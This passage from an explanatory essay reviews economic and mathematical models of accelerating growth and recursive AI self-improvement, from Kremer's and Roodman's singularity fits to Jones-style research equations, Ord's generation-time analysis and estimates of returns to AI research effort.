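Kremer also tested the theory by comparing isolated regions. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The larger regions started with more people, so under the theory they should have developed faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of getting this order at random is 1 in 120. But there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could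 farm. With g set to match the Old World, the model predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, about a sixth of Kremer's estimate.

The same theory explains why the acceleration ended. As technology improved faster, population had to grow faster to keep incomes down. Eventually it couldn't keep up, and incomes rose. Beyond a certain level of income, parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on educating each child. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. More technology no longer led to more people, which ended the feedback between the two.

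AI might close the loop again. Extra output no longer produces extra people, but it can pay for extra computers, and if AI systems can do research, more computers mean more researchers. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as turning money into researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* makes a related argument about production as a whole. In many standard growth models, growth becomes explosive once machines can replace workers very effectively, because more machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. The new loop could run much faster than the old one, since it takes a few years to build a data centre and more than twenty to raise a researcher. But unless AI can do nearly all the work, slow population growth will continue to hold research back.

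### Steps or a smooth curve

Population became a poor measure of economic progress once people started getting richer, so later researchers switched to world output. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) used 54 estimates going back to two million BC. Most came from the economist Brad De Long, who had worked out ancient output from population figures. Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, with transitions between them, described the data well.

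| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004.

Industry starts so late in the table because the model's move from farming to industry is very gradual. The model implies growth of roughly 5% a year between 2000 and 2020. World output took about nineteen years to double after 2000, which is less than 4% a year, although De Long's series also includes an allowance for new and better goods.

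Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If a fourth mode brought a similar jump, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. If each mode lasts until output has grown by a similar factor, Hanson's estimates put the start of the fourth in 1976 or 1996. Counting the growth within each mode slightly differently gives 2067 or 2075. These forecasts rest on two transitions between economic modes, plus an earlier one from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters.

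Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a smooth curve but allowed for luck. His preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s × output^B + δ + random shock.

The first term is the feedback from the size of the economy to its growth, δ covers steady losses such as wear and tear, and the shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55. When the model starts from the 2019 economy, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of its possible futures. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, assuming the equation is right and will stay right.

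*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a critique by Ben Garfinkel, tests and rejects the hypothesis that B equals 1, which Kremer's simple model implies. Roodman correctly replied in a comment that any B above zero still produces a singularity, though the date may be very far off if B is small.

Roodman also found that since 1960 growth has fallen further and further below what the model predicts. As a result, the median explosion year moved from 2031, using data up to 2000, to 2047, using data up to 2019. When Roodman fitted the same equation to population alone, the median year was 2175.

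Both models describe the past reasonably well, but they differ in what counts as evidence about the future. If growth depends smoothly on the size of the economy, six decades of growth below the curve are evidence against a singularity by mid-century. If growth comes in modes, those decades are very weak evidence either way, because steady growth is normal until the next mode arrives.

### Kurzweil's list of events

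Kurzweil traced the acceleration back further, to the origin of life. His law of accelerating returns holds that each advance in evolution, first biological and then technological, helps bring about the next one sooner. As evidence, he used fifteen lists of major events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line.

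The physicist Theodore Modis had assembled many of these lists for his own research. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he criticised Kurzweil's use of them, arguing that the events were chosen subjectively and that the lists were not independent of one another. He also expected the trend to level off into an S-curve, as natural growth usually does.

Another problem with the chart is that people know more about recent events than distant ones, so almost any list of important events gets sparser towards the past. If the gap between each event and the next is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present, the events crowd together at the present. A historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar chart that pointed to 1900. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a separate projection of computing power, so the chart adds little support for it.

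### Nordhaus's tests

If information technology were about to set off an economic singularity, signs of it should appear in economic statistics. Yet in his 2024 book, Kurzweil himself calls the slow growth of measured productivity since the 1990s a great economic mystery (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*).

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) worked out what the signs of one would be. As computing gets cheaper, its effect on the economy depends on how easily it can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes a growing share of total costs, so growth speeds up. If it is below 1, computing's share shrinks and the inputs that remain scarce limit growth. In a simulation where the elasticity was 1.25 and computing improved by 10% a year,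 growth looked ordinary for decades and became extremely high after about seventy years.

Nordhaus then applied six tests to data for the United States, mostly ending between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
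| Capital's share of income is rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is outgrowing output at an increasing rate | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Rising slowly | Positive |
| Productivity is speeding up outside the computer industries | No broad speed-up | Negative |

The last test looks for gains that official statistics miss in the computer industries but that should show up among their customers. Nordhaus extended the trends from the two positive tests to estimate when economic growth might pass 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity. Both estimates were about a century away or more.

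The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by the mid-2010s. The projections are much weaker, because Nordhaus assumed that capital's share of income would keep rising by a constant number of percentage points a year, while in his own model the shift towards capital accelerates. His linear extrapolation is therefore bound to give too late a date.

Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since turned the six tests into a regular tracker. It uses fixed rules to judge how strongly each indicator points to take-off and records the results over time so that readers can compare them with older trends. The lab cautions that positive readings would be consistent with explosive growth but not prove that it was coming.

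### How much a fitted curve can show

The studies rely on much of the same weak ancient data. Kremer, De Long and Roodman all took most of their early population figures from one 1978 atlas, and the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose income estimates Roodman used, also relied heavily on it for years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Several good fits to these numbers are therefore not independent confirmations. Roodman used margins of error of 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. When he shifted the whole series up or down by amounts based on those margins, the explosion year stayed between 2043 and 2050, but this doesn't test for errors that change the shape of the curve.

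Kremer has a good answer to part of this problem. Ancient growth was so slow that even a large percentage error in it is tiny compared with modern growth rates. So the data are good enough to show that growth sped up enormously, but not whether it did so smoothly or in steps.

The choice of function matters at least as much. A hyperbola always reaches infinity at a finite date, so fitting one to data can only estimate that date, not test whether there is one. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a humorous blog post from 2026, describes fitting hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and getting a date in 2034. A straight line fits four of the measures better, including test scores and the cost of running models. The date came entirely from the fifth, a count of research papers about surprising new behaviour in AI.

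Even an excellent fit to past data can't show when the process behind it will stop. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that with their formula Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The predictions seemed to be getting better just before the growth rate peaked. Population totals could not have shown them that richer parents would have fewer children.

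Forecasts of steady growth have the same weakness. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and many economists expect a similar rate to continue. But Roodman points out that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth, because standard models produce steady growth only if economists assume that some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the economy. When population, capital and technology all depend on output, growth almost always speeds up or collapses. In one of his simulations, Roodman added a natural resource that production uses up. Output shot upwards, exhausted the resource and fell to zero.

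## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

A curve fitted to past growth leaves out the reasons for it. People who model recursive self-improvement start with the reasons. They write down how fast researchers make progress, put AI systems in the researchers' place and work out what happens to the pace. Most of them borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

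dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the state of technology. In models of AI, it usually means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the same performance takes half as much computing power. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

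The exponents λ and β do most of the work. λ measures how much output rises when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they get in each other's way and duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as progress accumulates. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

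growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5, a field that has become four times as efficient needs twice the research output to keep growing at the same percentage rate. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore falls for any β above zero. Jones suggested that technology kept growing exponentially only because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, also grew exponentially.

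### Replacing the researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation and collecting the powers of A gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constants, A grows at a rate proportional to A^p, with a growth exponent of

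p = 1 + λ − β

Better algorithms now slow progress by using up the easy ideas, but also speed it up by supplying more researchers. The percentage growth rate keeps rising if p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

The ratio r also applies when humans do all the research. If the number of researchers grows at a steady n% a year, the growth rate of efficiency (A) settles at r × n% a year, the rate at which the added researchers just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Efficiency then doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Forecasters can therefore try to estimate r from the history of human research, before AI takes it over.

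The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it speeds up also depends on β, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, p is 1.5 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is still 2, but p is only 1.2 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last.

The change at r = 1 is also less abrupt than it looks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 analysis from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through a case where r is 0.7, so progress slows. If efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, the later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in ten months.

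With C held fixed, this is a model of a software intelligence explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from other fields of research and from the wider economy. It finds that growth becomes explosive if all the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

### One case solved

Take p = 1.5, measure time in years and choose units in which A starts at 1:

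dA/dt = A^1.5

Dividing both sides by A^1.5 and integrating gives

2 − 2/√A = t, and therefore A = 4 / (2 − t)²

A reaches 4 after 1 year, 16 after 1.5 years and 64 after 1.75 years. At t = 2 the denominator is zero and A is infinite.

For any p above 1, the time to the singularity is 1/((p − 1) × g), where g is the starting growth rate. With p = 1.5 and a starting rate of 100% a year, that is 1/0.5, or 2 years. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, showed that an exponent of (n + 1)/n puts the singularity at year n. An exponent of 1.1 therefore puts it at year 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at year 100. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent as low as 2 produced a singularity at all.

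This is awkward for forecasting, because a small error in p near 1 can move the date by decades or remove it altogether.

The formula can be useful even if it holds only for a while. In the solved case, A passes 1,000 only 23 days before the singularity, so the formula could be right for nearly all of the two years even if efficiency hit a hard limit at a thousand times its starting level.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

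Nothing guarantees that progress depends on a fixed power of A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published in August 2026, therefore starts from a more general equation, in which f can be any function:

dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times all the way from the starting level, A₀, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

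t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the model has a singularity at t*; otherwise, A stays finite at all times. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f must stay above zero, since otherwise growth stalls. When f is a fixed power of A, as in the standard model, the integral is finite for every power above 1, so all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity.

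That is a quirk of using powers. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A × log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential, but the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t). If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Going from n doublings to n + 1 takes about 1/n years, and the sum of these times is infinite.

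Progress might follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they all learned a little from one another. After working this out, Ord found that Kurzweil had suggested the same equation in 2003 for the same reason. Kurzweil preferred it because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

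However, small changes to the equation can change this result. Moravec had found that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity, and Ord accepts that progress could leave this narrow range if researchers duplicate each other's work or run short of easy ideas. At the fastest growth rates, whether a model reaches infinity also matters little in practice, because a model in which AI becomes trillions of times more efficient within four years no longer describes the real world.

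Early data can show that growth is accelerating without showing that it will become infinite at a finite date. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure stays finite at every date. Someone who had only the standard model in mind would read the same data as hyperbolic growth and try to estimate when the singularity will occur. The blow-up condition depends on f at every level of A, including levels nobody has reached, so measurements can't settle whether it holds without an assumption about how the pattern continues. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but it describes only the range of progress it was estimated from.

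### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equations so far also assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. For AI, each step may take months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, and whether a singularity is possible depends on it.

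The simplest example goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. As Ord retells it, AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the artificial researchers running on them also double in speed and finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

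so every doubling is over by the end of year 4.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) used a slightly more complicated model that included money. The cost of computing halves every four years if only human computer scientists work on it, and every two years once machines have doubled the size of that community. A fixed annual budget goes to buying more machines. If one year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the singularity take less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and forecast that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11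 years.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas in the original series they are infinitely fast. From then on, they double four times a year, a 16-fold increase each year. The singularity no longer occurs, but computers still become a million times faster in under eight years.

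Ord proves that when progress comes in steps, a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A has no upper bound. The finite total allows infinitely many steps to fit into a limited period. If either condition fails, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each step. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero, but that is not always enough.

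In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, as happens if one discovery halves the calculations a task needs and another doubles the calculations a chip can do. This assumption leads to a singularity, but he decided it was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker assumptions and found that growth is merely exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but that a singularity still occurs if it is proportional to the square of knowledge.

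The same contrast appears when progress comes in generations. If the first generation takes two years and the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the steps take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and there is no singularity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the steps take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. A singularity therefore doesn't require computers to double in speed with each generation, as they do in Solomonoff's example. Moravec later lowered the threshold to a speed-up that grows only slightly faster than n.

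### Does the missing singularity matter?

Ord concludes that singular growth is much harder to achieve than the standard model suggests, because generation times can hardly shrink to zero. He is right, but his conclusion is less reassuring than it seems. He gives two extreme examples to show how sharp his theorem is.

Self-improvement without a singularity can look far more explosive to people living through it than self-improvement with one. In one example, the nth step takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time grows without limit as steps are added, so there is no singularity. Yet if A starts at 1, it rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two units of time. In the other example, the nth step takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about 100.6 units of time, but at time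 100, A has gained only about 516.

The standard model behaves similarly when dA/dt = A^1.5 and the gains arrive only at the end of each three-month generation. At year 2, when the continuous version becomes infinite, A is about 18. It reaches about 1,700 at year 3 and about 400 billion at year 4. The fixed generation time removes the singularity and delays the explosive growth by a year or two.

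In Solomonoff's example, growth settled at a steady 16-fold a year only because each step brought the same gain, a doubling. In the standard model with p above 1, each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last because more AI researchers are working during it. Ord finds it quite plausible that the gains per step would stay constant, but he doesn't derive this.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) questions the standard model's assumption that λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is constant. With a constant λ, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, even if there are already a trillion of them, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers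 join the staff of a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they need several rounds of building and testing, and each round has to wait for the one before.

Trammell therefore adds another ingredient, the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together. Software that lets many AI agents work as a team is one example. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. The outcome depends on how fast those means improve:

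- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard results survive.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it climb indefinitely.

The last case looks a lot like Solomonoff's example with the three-month floor. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion of some kind, but he objects that the usual argument from r leaves out this coordinating technology, and that little is known about how fast it improves.

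### The phases of an explosion

In Ord's account, an intelligence explosion goes through four phases if generation times have a minimum and the gain per step stays roughly constant.

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | People set the pace | Exponential |
| Automation | AI does more of the work and the generation time falls | Super-exponential |
| Machine speed | The generation time can't fall any further | Exponential, but much faster |
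| Levelling off | A approaches its ceiling | S-curve |

Progress accelerates only during the automation phase. A hyperbola might fit that phase well, but extending it would give a date for a singularity that never comes. Still, progress might be many times faster by the end of the phase than before it. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

How much faster the machine-speed phase is depends on which improvement loop is driving progress. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the underlying model, in seconds. Designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Extrapolating from the fastest loop would be a mistake, because the quick loops cover only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and an agent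 that keeps redesigning the scaffold around an unchanged model will probably run out of improvements soon. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for training by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The level at which an intelligence explosion would stop is just as uncertain. It could stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, although people often assume that only those limits would stop it. For example, neural networks might reach the best they can do, or the training data might lack some skills.

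### More researchers or better ones

These models describe explosive growth, but not obviously in intelligence. They turn Jones's equation into a feedback loop by setting L = C × A, which counts AI researchers and treats them as interchangeable. Doubling A therefore doubles the number of systems without making any of them more able. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". Forethought acknowledges that the same is true of its simplest model. The approach appeals to researchers because they can measure how much computing a task takes but can't agree on how to measure intelligence.

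*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the institute GovAI, gives an example of the problem with assuming that only the total quantity of research labour matters. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and it is no easier to believe that a large number of mediocre AI systems would do better than him.

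Solomonoff raised a similar concern as an afterthought in his 1985 essay. He thought that multiplying a single machine's capacity by n would raise its scientific output by much more than n, because scientists can exchange ideas only slowly and in words, while each part of a large machine can access everything in the others. If he was right, a model that counts only the number of researchers omits most of the feedback.

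Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on them per unit of computing power. Humans do the remaining tasks. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

The tasks that AI can't do eventually limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve, the bottleneck Thorstad described. If AI does 90% of the tasks instantly, and extra work on one task can't make up for less on another, research speeds up only tenfold. If tasks can substitute for one another as much as Tadepalli assumes in the baseline case, the limit is about 370-fold. That is enough for a very large burst of progress, but not to make that progress self-sustaining.

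Gains in capability alone fail for a different reason. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs just as much computing power to run, the same chips have to cover more work. Total research can't exceed what the human researchers and a fixed number of AI researchers can do together, however many tasks AI can do. Progress then slows, as it does in Jones's original equation when the number of researchers is fixed.

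A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

In this version, A is the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by μ%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is between 0 and 1. The condition on the left concerns efficiency. If A is measured in units of efficiency, η equals 1 and this condition becomes the familiar r > 1. The condition on the right concerns capability and is easier to meet when tasks substitute for one another more easily. In the long run, the slower kind of progress determines the overall pace. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases. This figure reflects how unsettled the evidence is and is not the probability of an explosion.

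Ord and Tadepalli appear to disagree about which way the efficiency models err. Ord regards them as something of a lower bound, since an AI that could make itself more efficient could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli finds that looking at efficiency alone overstates the chance of an explosion. They differ because they have different stages of automation in mind. Ord discusses a model in which AI already does all the research, so no human task can hold it up, while in Tadepalli's model the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Tadepalli's warning therefore applies as long as people do some essential part of the work, because a high r for efficiency isn't enough for an explosion at that stage. Ord's argument becomes the stronger one once AI no longer depends on human work.

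Even Tadepalli's model cannot represent a system that is better at research than any human, such as the greater-than-human mind that Good and Vinge described. Its measure of capability covers only tasks that people can do, so an AI with superhuman judgement about which experiments to run would count as a cheaper way of doing what people already do. Within a single task, the model treats brilliant work as equivalent to adequate work at lower cost. The same assumption made the comparison with Radford absurd, though here it applies on a smaller scale and distorts the result less. Ord lists modelling an actual intelligence explosion as future work.

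## Estimates of how fast research returns diminish

Whether the models predict an explosion depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort. Forecasters estimate r from the record of human research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency triples in a year (about 1.58 doublings) while effort grows 2.5-fold (about 1.32 doublings), r is 1.58/1.32, or about 1.2. If effort had grown fourfold, r would be about 0.8, and fully automated research would slow down instead of speeding up.

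This division gives the right answer only if efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. The result is too low if progress is still speeding up in response to a recent surge of effort, and too high if progress is slowing.

### Evidence from other industries

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, collected data on research effort and progress across industries, products and firms. They found effort rising and research productivity falling everywhere they looked. Their best-known example, which Thorstad used, is the 18-fold rise in the research needed to keep Moore's law going.

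Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1, although people often cite it against an intelligence explosion. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, which makes r about 5. Similar data for the whole American economy from 1930 to 2015 give an r of only about 0.4, yet β is above zero in both cases. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower.

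In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, Alston and Pardey (2022) accept that the number of agricultural researchers has grown much faster than farm productivity, but deny that this means researchers have become less productive. The disagreement hardly matters for r, which depends only on the two growth rates.

### Estimates for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways of estimating r. The simplest is the division above. The others are linear regression and two methods that allow for random ups and downs in progress, one for fields with plenty of data and one for fields with little. Computer chess is one of the few fields with plenty of data, because the open-source program Stockfish has a detailed record of improvement from 2013 to 2024, including a jump in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. In most fields, researchers know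 only an average rate of progress, so their estimates of r depend partly on what they assumed beforehand.

Forethought lists central estimates for five kinds of software from the research group Epoch AI, where all three of these authors worked.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
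| Programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 3.5 |

Only the field with the best data has an estimate below 1. But Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of the five fields to modern AI, and the 90% range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4.

Measuring effort is difficult. In chess, effort could mean the people working on the top programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group can grow much faster, which gives a lower r. Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't add up all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no available measure of effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. In such cases the division still produces a value for r, but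 the data don't support the equation behind it.

Forethought adjusted the estimates for what they leave out. Fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run might double r, and so might entirely new capabilities. Including these gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not. The final range is largely informed opinion, because Forethought set the size of each adjustment by judgement.

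The most recent estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and measures effort by the number of published papers. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, and the ranges for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7.

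Paper counts miss engineers who publish nothing and ideas that come from neighbouring fields. For example, most language models use shortcuts between layers that researchers first developed for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two-thirds of effort, roughly its share of research spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r comes out just below 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher. But if computing does count for two-thirds of effort, automating only the labour would cut every estimate to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1.

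### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the paper-count estimates to work out how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. Their calculation takes four steps:

1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The growth rate of efficiency is therefore proportional to A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
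3. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings.
4. At the current pace, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

This assumes that r stays at the same level while AI becomes several hundred times more efficient, and that nothing else holds progress back.

The result is less certain than the estimates of r it uses, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while most economists would expect less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope only that the ratio is about right. If the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 44 months with a λ of 0.5.

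The same equation makes efficiency infinite at month 19, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues accept that the model must eventually break down, and by month 17 it is close to that point. Their starting point is cautious, though, because they use today's pace even though they estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers once AI reaches expert level. With that many researchers, even the first doubling should take less than 4.5 months.

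### How fast efficiency is growing

A doubling every 4.5 months is about a sixfold gain each year. But the estimate of r for language models assumes a threefold gain each year, so the tenfold calculation combines two different assumptions about the current rate of progress.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, shows how widely such estimates vary. A 2024 study led by Ho estimated a threefold yearly gain from pretraining, the long first stage of training, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 64. A 2025 study he led found a gain of six-, ten- or twentyfold, depending on the method. His best guess for all stages of training together is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

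The growth of effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The table gives r for several combinations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effort doubles | Effort triples | Effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
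| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Any of these could be roughly right, and they cover everything from a quick fizzle to a violent explosion.

The estimates of efficiency differ so much because companies rarely reveal how much computing power they used to train a model, and because most tests soon stop being useful as models reach the top scores. One method compares the computing power used to train models with similar scores. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. Extrapolated over a year, that is an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Epoch AI discards such cases, but they show how little data there is to average.

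It is also unclear what the estimates measure, because the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes experiments by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. Extrapolating this trend to about 10²³ calculations, the size of the largest runs of recent years, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from the Transformer and later improvements, or about 2.2-fold a year.

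Nearly all of that gain came from switching to the Transformer and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. So efficiency could have kept rising for years without many new ideas, because companies trained larger models, which benefit more from these two changes. In that case, the usual method attributes gains from extra computing power to researchers, and r would be lower if hardware were fixed. Josephson (2025) adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test.

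This evidence also has gaps. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment larger than 10¹⁸ calculations, so they had to extrapolate the trend by five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test improvements in training data, which may account for much of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest that researchers may have looked for ideas that help large models because they expected more computing power. If computing power were fixed, researchers might look for ideas that work well in small training runs.

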